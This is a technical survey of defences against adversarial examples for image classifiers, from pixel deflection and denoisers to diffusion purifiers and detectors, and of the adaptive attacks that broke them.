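Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) observed in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* that classifiers tolerate a small amount of natural noise, and that the attacks they examined changed pixels all over the image, regardless of where the object was. They therefore added their own noise, mostly in the background.

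The defence first estimates where the object is. It uses class activation maps, which show how strongly each part of the image supports a given class. An attack usually changes the network's first choice but leaves the correct class among the top few, so the defence averages the maps for the top five classes, giving each class half the weight of the one before it. It then repeats the following steps:

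1. Choose a pixel at random and read the map's value there, between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the map's value is lower, replace the pixel with another one from a small square around it.

An attempt to replace a pixel has a 10% chance of succeeding on the object, where the map value is 0.9, and a 90% chance in the background, where it is 0.1. The standard setting makes 100 attempts, so it changes only about 0.1% of the pixels.

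The defence then applies wavelet denoising. A wavelet transform describes the image as a sum of patterns at different places and scales, each with a coefficient. The defence moves every coefficient towards zero by a threshold, stopping at zero, and then rebuilds the image. This removes weak patterns, which are often noise. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.05 becomes 0.

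Prakash and colleagues took a majority vote over ten runs on ImageNet images that a 50-layer ResNet had classified correctly. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 4.8% to 98.0%, and under FGSM from 20.0% to 81.5%. The Carlini-Wagner result is weak evidence for pixel deflection in particular, since JPEG compression alone gave 85.5% and wavelet denoising alone gave 95.4%. Against FGSM, denoising alone gave 40.6% and pixel deflection alone gave 79.7%, so the random pixel replacements accounted for most of the improvement.

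None of these attacks took account of the defence. Prakash and colleagues also left out PGD, saying that it does not scale well to large images. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used PGD, with BPDA for the pixel replacements. With a budget of 4 levels, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Targeted attacks succeeded on 97% of images, where success meant that the classifier gave the chosen label in nine runs out of ten.

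The defence wrongly assumed that attackers would keep perturbing images without regard to their content or to the denoising step. An attacker who takes the defence into account when computing the perturbation can make one that survives both the pixel replacement and the denoising. Replacing only a few pixels protects accuracy on clean images, but it also leaves most of the attacker's pixels in place.

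### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, changed how the network receives its pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks' nearly linear behaviour, and this encoding was meant to break the linearity. With l levels, it turns a value x into a row of l digits, and the k-th digit is

1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the six cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.6. An attacker who can change a value by at most 0.031 can move this one only between 0.629 and 0.691, which changes no digits. But the same attacker can raise a value of 0.68 to 0.711, which adds a seventh 1. If pixel values were evenly spread, about 56% of them would be close enough to a cut-off for the attacker to change a digit.

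Ordinary gradient steps do not work on these digits, so Buckman and colleagues built their own iterative attack, LS-PGA, which searches over the encoded values. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, the attack reduced a network with the encoding to 50% accuracy. When they also trained the network on seven steps of LS-PGA, accuracy rose to 79.16%, which they compared with a previous best of 50.00%.

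In their own tests, the white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%, which suggested that the white-box test overstated the defence's robustness. Athalye and colleagues' BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no encoding. Without adversarial training, the encoded network scored 1% at half the perturbation budget and 0% at the full budget.

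The encoding therefore made adversarial training worse. Buckman and colleagues trained and tested the network with LS-PGA, assuming that it came close to the worst change within the budget. It did not, so the network learned to resist a weak attack, and testing with the same attack could not reveal the problem.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, moved the randomness inside the network. They argued from game theory that when one side's gain is the other's loss, the best strategy is often to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses.

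For each layer with activations hⱼ, the values it passes on to the next layer, the defence computes

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

It draws r activations with these probabilities, returning each to the pool before the next draw. It sets any activation that it never drew to zero and scales up the others:

hⱼ ← hⱼ / (1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ)

The denominator is the probability of drawing hⱼ at least once, so the scaling keeps the average unchanged. In a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and r = 4, the 4 has a 40% chance of being picked in each draw. It survives with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87 and is then scaled to 4.6. The 1 survives with probability 0.34 and is scaled to 2.9. Dropout, an older technique, gives every activation the same probability of being removed. Pruning mostly the small ones does less harm, so Dhillon and colleagues could apply their method to an already trained network.

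They tested it on CIFAR-10 mostly with FGSM, averaging the gradient over several random draws. They also plotted results for one iterative attack, which they said required more computation and was noisier than on an ordinary network. Athalye and colleagues overlooked this result when they wrote that the evaluation used only single-step attacks. They reported that their own attack, which averaged ten gradients at every step, reduced accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

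That result was wrong for the defence as published. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that Carlini's re-implementation did not average the network's outputs over many random runs, as the original defence does. Without this averaging, Carlini had to draw twice as many activations per layer to keep clean accuracy at about 83%, so the network he attacked pruned too little. Against a correct version, with outputs averaged over 100 runs, the attack produced its target label on fewer than half the images, even after more than 10,000 steps.

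Dhillon and Carlini then computed adversarial examples on the same network without pruning, and 70% of them produced the target label on the pruned one. They therefore used BPDA, keeping the pruning when computing the output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy at 0.031 to 0.1%. The original verdict was right, but for two years the published evidence did not support it. Dhillon and Carlini could trace the error only because both teams had released their code.

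The transferred examples also show the flaw in the game-theoretic argument. Randomising helps when the options have different weaknesses, as rock, paper and scissors do. But Dhillon and colleagues designed the pruning to make every random version of the network behave much like the original, so these versions shared most of its adversarial examples.

### Whether secrecy would help

Guo and colleagues responded to the attack by saying that their defence may be stronger if the attacker does not know the exact quilting process. Athalye and colleagues reported this in a footnote without disputing it. They agreed that a defender may keep some things secret, but thought a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send images to the classifier. An attacker with that access could try a method such as SPSA, which needs only the classifier's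 outputs.

Keeping the random draws secret did not protect any of the defences described here. A private collection of patches would hide more, but an attacker who knew that the defence used quilting could build a similar collection from public photographs. This substitute could plausibly work, but neither team reported testing one.

A defence is in a much weaker position if it relies on attackers not knowing that it exists. Athalye and Carlini call an attacker without this knowledge "oblivious". Carlini and Wagner had earlier introduced this attacker only to show that some defences fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Many older schemes already withstand such attacks, and a serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence. Even a black-box attacker, in Athalye and Carlini's usage, knows which defence is running and lacks only its exact parameters. By that standard,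 Guo and colleagues' "gray-box" attacker, who has all the network's weights but does not know about the transformation, lacks the more useful piece of information.

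## Cleaning the input with learned denoisers and generative models

JPEG compression and quilting use fixed procedures, but other groups trained neural networks to clean the images. Some trained a network on attacked images to undo the damage. Others used a generative model, a network that learns what ordinary images look like, to replace each input with a similar image that better matched what the model had learned.

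### A denoiser guided by the classifier

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, placed a denoising network called a U-Net in front of an unchanged Inception v3. The first half of the U-Net shrinks the image in stages to small feature maps, and the second half enlarges these back to full size. Links between the halves carry maps of each size straight across, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the smallest maps. The U-Net estimates the attacker's change, and the defence subtracts this estimate from the image. On clean ImageNet images, the U-Net reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 75.3%, while an autoencoder that lacked these links and had to rebuild the whole image reduced it to 58.3%.

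Liao and colleagues first trained the U-Net to minimise the pixel difference between the cleaned image and the original. Against attacks of 16 levels on networks used in training, the U-Net cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The autoencoder left a larger error of 0.0360, but accuracy was 36.7%.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the remaining error at each layer l of the classifier:

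Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁ / ‖fₗ(x)‖₁

Here x is the clean image, x̂ the denoised image and fₗ the output of layer l. The error was small in the pixels but grew through the layers. By the top layer it was close to the error for an image that had not been denoised, and far above the error caused by Gaussian noise.

The weighted-sum classifier from the start of this reference shows how this can happen. Its cat image scores +0.5, and an attack of 8 levels lowers the score by 0.96. A denoiser that removes 40% of every pixel's change still leaves a drop of 0.58, so the label remains "dog". Random errors of the full 8 levels would typically shift the score by only 0.017, which would leave the label as "cat". The denoised image still has the lower pixel loss, because its errors are smaller.

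Liao and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's upper-layer outputs instead of the pixels:

L = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁

They tried the last convolutional layer and the logits as layer l, and another version used the ordinary classification loss with the correct label. In each version, they trained only the denoiser and kept the classifier's weights fixed. The training set contained 210,000 adversarial images, made from 30,000 photographs with FGSM and iterative FGSM on three networks.

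In the table, "familiar networks" means attacks on networks that were also used to produce training images. The other attacks were made with Inception v4, which was not used to produce any training images. Each figure is an average over FGSM and a four-step iterative attack.

| Defence | Clean | Familiar networks, 4 levels | Familiar networks, 16 levels | Inception v4, 4 levels | Inception v4, 16 levels |
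|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Denoiser, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Denoiser, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Denoiser, label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

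The denoiser also worked for a network that had not guided its training. The logit-loss version, trained with Inception v3, raised a ResNet's accuracy at a perturbation of 16 pixel levels from 38.4% to 71.7%. A version of the defence won the 2017 competition.

Images cleaned with the logit-loss denoiser contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images. The denoiser tended to subtract more than the attacker had added, and it made other changes that helped the classifier. Liao and colleagues therefore described it as transforming images to make them easier to classify, as well as removing noise.

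Their paper calls the attacks on familiar networks "white-box", but acknowledges in a footnote that the correct term is "oblivious", since the attacker ignores the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. With a perturbation budget of 4 levels, they reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the chosen label every time. They needed neither BPDA nor EOT, because the U-Net is differentiable and has no randomness, so an attacker can treat it as extra layers of the network. The U-Net was trained to remove perturbations computed on undefended networks, but not perturbations computed against itself.

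### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, trained a PixelCNN on clean images only. A PixelCNN assigns a probability to an image by predicting its values one at a time, row by row:

p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The defence looks for the most probable image within a fixed L∞ distance of the input. An exact search is impractical, so the defence cleans each value once, in order. For each value, the PixelCNN gives a probability for each of the 256 levels, based on the values already cleaned, and the defence picks the most likely level within 16 of the input. For an input value of 120, the allowed levels are 104 to 136. If the model gives 5% to level 127, 9% to level 140 and less than 5% to every other level, the defence chooses 127 because 140 is out of range.

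On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend reduced an ordinary ResNet's clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. Against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, it raised accuracy from 15% to 46% under FGSM, from 0% to 46% under iterative FGSM, and from 0% to 78% under Carlini-Wagner. The robustness claimed for PixelDefend alone is therefore 46%, its lowest score under attack. Combined with single-step adversarial training, it reached 69%, or 70% when it left likely-looking images unchanged.

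Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole defence by unrolling the cleaning procedure into one very deep network. The network's gradients vanished, so the attack returned the original images unchanged, and it took about ten hours to process 100 images. They also argued that because the PixelCNN and the classifier had been trained separately, a change that fooled one was unlikely to fool the other.

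Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the unrolled network. PixelDefend changes each value by at most 16 levels, so the identity function is a reasonable substitute for it when computing the gradient. The attack reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.031. They used a newer PixelCNN because a trained model was available, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since Uesato and colleagues' SPSA attack had a similar result. Adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained classifier did not make it more robust.

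### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator G turns a short vector z of random numbers into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generated images look realistic. To classify an input x, the defence searches for

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

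and gives the classifier G(z*) instead of x. The usual search takes 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting vectors. The classifier never receives the attacker's pixels, and every image it does receive comes from a generator trained on clean data.

Accuracy depends heavily on the number of starts and steps in the search. On MNIST, with 100 steps, accuracy on clean images was 70% with one start and over 99% with 20. Under a black-box FGSM attack at ε = 0.3, accuracy rose from 80% with 25 steps to 93% with 400, then fell to 91% with 1,600. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search begins to reproduce some of the attacker's noise.

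In their white-box tests, four MNIST classifiers kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The researchers attributed this to the search loop, because an attacker would have to compute gradients through it. These results show two of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM, but only 91% to 93% under black-box FGSM at the same budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack also failed on most images, even though it had no limit on how much it could change them.

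To find adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs, Athalye and colleagues minimised

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ shrinks as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. This succeeded for every digit, with an average change a little under one and a half times that needed without the defence.

A perfect search would leave these digits unchanged, but the real one usually alters them. It starts from random vectors rather than the attacker's z, and the distance it minimises has many local minima. If it stops at one of these, the image changes slightly, and the classifier may then label it correctly. A slight change is plausibly enough because the attack looks for the smallest change that works, which leaves the digit only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The theoretical attack therefore defeats Defense-GAN with a perfect search, but not the actual implementation,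 because the attacker cannot easily predict the search's errors.

The BPDA attack that left the actual Defense-GAN program with 55% accuracy had a budget corresponding to an L2 distance of about 4. That is nearly three times the average change that fooled the undefended classifier, so Defense-GAN did make the attack harder. But 55% is only an upper bound on its robustness. The identity function is a rougher approximation of Defense-GAN than of PixelDefend, because the generator can return an image that differs visibly from the input. An attack with a better approximation might lower the accuracy.

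### Whether adversarial images lie off the manifold

Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel arrangements look like natural images, and researchers often picture these images as a thin surface called the data manifold. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both assume that adversarial examples lie off this surface, unlike anything the classifier was trained on, and that moving them back should restore the right label.

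Song and colleagues found some support for this. For every attack they tried, their PixelCNN gave systematically lower probabilities to CIFAR-10 images changed by up to 8 levels than to clean ones. The model had no information about the attacks or the classifier.

However, random noise of the same size also made images improbable, and the ResNet still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 15% under FGSM and 0% under iterative FGSM. Moving an image off the manifold is therefore not enough to cause many errors. The direction of the change matters much more, as it does for the weighted sum.

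The adversarial digits from the GAN suggest that an image can fool a classifier without leaving the manifold, since they lie exactly on the surface that the generator describes. This surface is only a model of real handwriting, so the digits may still be off the true manifold, but the defence can only move images to the surface it has learned. PixelDefend's failure supports the same conclusion, because under the BPDA attack the classifier mislabelled images that the defence had already moved towards higher probability.

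The likelihood tests also used attacks that were not designed to produce probable images. The results show how probable the images from those attacks tend to be under the generative model, but an attacker who knows about the model can search for adversarial images that are more probable.

### Diffusion models as purifiers

The GAN and PixelCNN of 2017 were weak image models by later standards, so it was possible that the idea needed only a better model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tested this with a defence called DiffPure. It adds Gaussian noise to the input,

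x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

where n is random noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t* increases. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, adding a little fresh noise at each stage, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise increases, but their proof does not establish how close they are at a useful noise level. If α = 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, an attack of 8 levels changes each value by 0.063. The noise in each value is about five times as large, which hides the individual change. Over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, though, the attacker's change has a length of 3.3, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so the overall pattern is not erased.

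Too much noise would destroy the object along with the attack. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean one:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

Here δ is the attacker's change, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ grows with t*. The bound is smallest when the defence adds no noise, and then it equals the size of δ. It explains why t* should be small, but it does not guarantee that purification removes any of δ.

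Nie and colleagues attacked the whole defence by computing gradients through the denoising steps with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing every step in memory. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget, they reported accuracy up to 5.44 percentage points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. Against types of attack not used in adversarial training, the advantage was as much as 36 points.

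Later evaluations removed DiffPure's lead on CIFAR-10. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) quote its original robust accuracy as 71.29%. That fell to 51.13% under the procedure recommended in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), and to 45.83% under ADBM's stronger attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the original figure as 70.64% and also concludes that early papers overestimated the gains. The adversarially trained networks in Huang and colleagues' 2026 comparison scored between 55% and 72%, although under a different attack.

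*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, all difficulties familiar from 2018. BPDA is also less useful against diffusion purifiers than it was against PixelDefend. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly. A high score under BPDA is therefore weak evidence that these defences are robust.

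Testing purifiers properly takes a lot of computation. *NADD* (2026) notes that denoising can take several hundred steps, and its own attacks average over 20 random draws. To save computation, *Divide and Conquer* (2025) followed earlier work in testing on 512 images. At accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so small differences between purifiers could be due to chance.

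Researchers also disagree about why diffusion purification works. *Keep It Real* (2025) still describes the aim as moving images back to the natural manifold. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random noise in advance, and concluded that the models rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot really remove the perturbation. No real attacker would know the noise, but the test separates the two explanations. *Shared Vulnerabilities* partly agrees, finding that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often smooth the perturbation or redirect it.

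The claim to protect against unseen attacks has also weakened. *TARO* (2026) tested a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with DiffBreak, an attack that makes broad, smooth changes which a denoiser tends to leave in place, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. DiffBreak limits perceived difference instead of L∞ or L2 distance, so this result is not comparable with the 45.83%. It still counts against DiffPure, whose main attraction was that it made no assumptions about the attack. TARO's own purifier did much better in the same test, but so far the only evidence for this is its designers' evaluation.

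Some newer methods use knowledge of attacks to train the purifier. Li and colleagues train theirs to turn noised adversarial images directly back into the clean originals, and *Towards Understanding* adds adversarial perturbations to the diffusion model's training. Both methods are closer to Liao and colleagues' denoiser than to PixelDefend, but unlike Liao and colleagues, their designers tested them against attackers who knew about the defence.

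## Detecting adversarial inputs

The denoisers and generative models in the last section have to turn an attacked image back into one that the classifier labels correctly. Detecting the attack looks easier, because the defence can then reject the image without labelling it, which is often enough. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects an adversarial image.

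### Detection rates and false alarms

Most detectors compute a score for each image and reject the image if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial images rejected, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images rejected. A stricter threshold raises both. Some papers summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

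In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ask designers to report both the detection rate and the false positive rate, and at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. A 5% false positive rate is high when attacks are rare. If a service receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, a detector with an 85% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 85 attacks but also rejects 4,995 clean images, so fewer than 2% of the images it rejects are adversarial.

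### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues reasoned that images carry more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the excess. Their detector removes some of it and checks whether the prediction changes:

1. Run the classifier on the image.
2. Make "squeezed" copies. One has fewer bits per colour value. Another has each pixel replaced by the median of a small window around it. A third averages similar patches from a wider area.
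3. Run the classifier on each copy and measure how far its probabilities are from those in step 1.
4. Reject the image if the largest distance exceeds a threshold.

With p(x) for the classifier's probabilities and s(x) for a squeezed copy, the score is

score = the maximum over squeezers s of ‖p(x) − p(s(x))‖₁

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after squeezing. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 2 for full confidence in two different classes. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck. For a clean image of a cat, the classifier gives (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) before squeezing and (0.82, 0.12, 0.06) after it, so the distance is 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.16. For an attacked image of a cat, it gives (0.06, 0.91, 0.03) before and (0.78, 0.17, 0.05) after, so the distance is 0.72 + 0.74 + 0.02 = 1.48. Xu and colleagues' threshold for CIFAR-10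 was 1.14, so the detector would accept the first image and reject the second.

"Feature Squeezing" set its detector's threshold using only clean images, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it. Against a range of attacks not designed to evade the detector, it caught 98.2% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, it also wrongly flagged 8.3% of new clean images. FGSM, the oldest attack, was the hardest to detect. The detector caught only 21% of successful FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, probably because FGSM makes larger changes, which survive mild squeezing.

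An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that the classifier gets wrong both before and after squeezing. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) extended the Carlini-Wagner attack with a penalty on the L1 distance and beat an earlier version of the detector on MNIST every time. Xu and colleagues ran this attack on their own MNIST network with a much stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. It still succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted as a success, and on 24% when it aimed for the least likely label.

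Xu and colleagues objected that many of these images looked obviously tampered with. When they clipped the finished perturbations to a maximum change of 0.3 per pixel, the success rate fell to 1% or less. But the largest change per pixel had averaged about 0.8 before clipping, so clipping could easily have ruined the adversarial examples. An attack that searched within the limit from the start might do much better. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later found that existing attacks with stronger settings got past the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion.

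### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, combined detection with purification. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on clean images only. Such a network should rebuild an ordinary image well and an unusual one badly. With ae(x) for the rebuilt image, MagNet works as follows:

1. Reject x if it is too far from ae(x).
2. Reject x if the classifier's probabilities for x and ae(x) differ too much. The measure here is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two.
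3. Otherwise, classify ae(x) instead of x.

The second step is close to feature squeezing with a learned squeezer. The third is meant for perturbations too small to detect.

Xu and colleagues compared MagNet and feature squeezing at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.40%, MagNet caught 95.6% of successful adversarial examples and feature squeezing caught 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, at a rate of 1.28%, MagNet caught 50.5% and feature squeezing caught 61.9%. Feature squeezing's earlier detection rates of 98.2% and 84.5% therefore depended heavily on allowing 4% to 5% false positives.

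Meng and Chen reported that MagNet failed against every white-box Carlini-Wagner example they computed on its autoencoder and classifier together. They argued that no defence could realistically withstand a white-box attacker, and proposed training several autoencoders and choosing one at random for each image. This raised accuracy to 80% against an attacker who could not predict the choice.

*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) showed that an attacker can defeat MagNet by training a separate copy of it and computing adversarial examples on that copy. Over 99% of attacks succeeded, with only slightly larger changes than an undefended network requires. Since this attacker never uses the defender's autoencoders, hiding the choice among them probably adds little protection. An attacker may not need to know that MagNet is in use. In *On the Limitation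 of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) evaded MagNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with examples computed on the undefended network, by keeping the sum of the absolute pixel changes small instead of their Euclidean length.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner's study covered ten earlier detectors from seven papers. Three trained a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data as a sum of patterns, starting with those that vary most. Two applied statistical tests, and the last two checked whether blurring the image or randomly changing the network altered the prediction.

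The study tested them against three attackers:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but has to train a substitute on different data.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse against zero-knowledge attackers than their designers had believed. One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of Carlini-Wagner examples, with a false positive rate of 28%.

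Some apparent signs of an attack were artifacts of the dataset. One detector used PCA to identify adversarial digits by their larger weights on the last principal components. In MNIST, these components mostly describe the border pixels, which are nearly always 0 in real digits but not in attacked ones. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference in weights did not appear on CIFAR-10.

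For the perfect-knowledge attack, Carlini and Wagner built the detector into the function under attack. Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logits for its N classes, and D(x) a detector output that is positive when the detector rejects x. They defined a classifier G with one extra class for rejected images:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)_N+1 = (D(x) + 1) · the maximum over j of Z(x)ⱼ

If the largest ordinary logit is 8 and D(x) is 0.5, the extra class scores 12, so G predicts the extra class. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra class scores only 4, so G predicts the ordinary class with the largest logit. The usual Carlini-Wagner attack on G that targets an ordinary class therefore has to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time.

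Another detector measured kernel density, which is high when the network's last hidden layer responds to an image much as it does to training images of the predicted class. Here they added a separate penalty:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + max( −log KDE(x′) − τ, 0 ) )

The term ℓ falls as the classifier's output moves towards the target label, and KDE is the image's estimated density. τ was set so that the penalty was zero once the image's density was higher than that of half the training images.

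The table gives the average L2 change that the attacks needed.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Kernel density detection nearly doubled the change an attacker had to make to an MNIST image, to a size that people begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it was useless even against an attacker who did not try to evade it, because 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

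The dropout detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off, and rejected images whose predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner then took a fixed set of random versions of the network and minimised the average loss over all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change to the image had to be about five times larger than before, but people still could not see it. They considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

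The limited-knowledge attacker did nearly as well. When the attacker and defender each had half the training data, attacks on the extra-class detector transferred 98% of the time, the same rate as without the detector, and needed only 4% more distortion.

An attack that uses a combined loss to fool the classifier and evade the detector can stall when a step towards the first goal works against the second. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) pursue one goal at a time and remove from each step the component along the other goal's gradient. Their attack reduced the accuracy of four newer detection defences to 0%, with a detection rate of 0%.

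### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how an image's neighbours are spaced. If points fill a flat sheet evenly, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the number of points inside it by 4. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by 8. The growth rate thus reveals the dimension, 2 or 3. With F(r) for the probability that another data point lies within distance r of x, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

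LID = the limit as r → 0 of r · F′(r) / F(r)

In practice, Ma and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

estimated LID = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data has around an image, using the distances to the image's nearest neighbours. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. Distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5, because in a space with many dimensions most neighbours are almost equally far away. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a high LID, since an attacker can move an image in any direction, including off the thin surface where natural images lie.

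Their detector estimates the LID at every layer of the network by comparing the layer's output for the image with its outputs for 100 clean images. A simple classifier then combines these values. They trained it on adversarial and clean images, and also on randomly noisy ones so that it would not flag harmless noise. On CIFAR-10 its AUC was 98.9% for Carlini-Wagner examples and 82.4% for FGSM, compared with 93.8% and 70.4% for a detector that combined kernel density and dropout uncertainty.

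Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with an LID penalty in the loss. It failed on at least 95.7% of images, but this was weak evidence of robustness because the set of nearest neighbours changes abruptly as an image is perturbed, which makes the gradient of the LID unreliable for guiding the attack. Athalye and colleagues had the same difficulty, so they ignored the detector and generated high-confidence adversarial examples. The detector passed 97% of these as benign, compared with 98% of clean images, and the defended classifier's accuracy was 5%.

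Ma and colleagues trained their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector on attacks at their default settings, which stop soon after the label changes. An image just over the class boundary probably has neighbours from several classes, which raises its LID, while one well inside the wrong class looks like an ordinary member of it. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found that the detector worked poorly when the attacker varied the attack's confidence setting or computed the adversarial examples on another network. Ma and colleagues had left varying the confidence to future work.

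### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier. Call a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The following classifier never rejects anything, and it is robust on x at distance ε/2:

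1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for an image x′ that it accepts, and return the label of x′.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any x′ it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector labels x′ correctly. For example, if the detector is robust to changes of 8 levels, the attacker and the search can each change the image by up to 4 levels.

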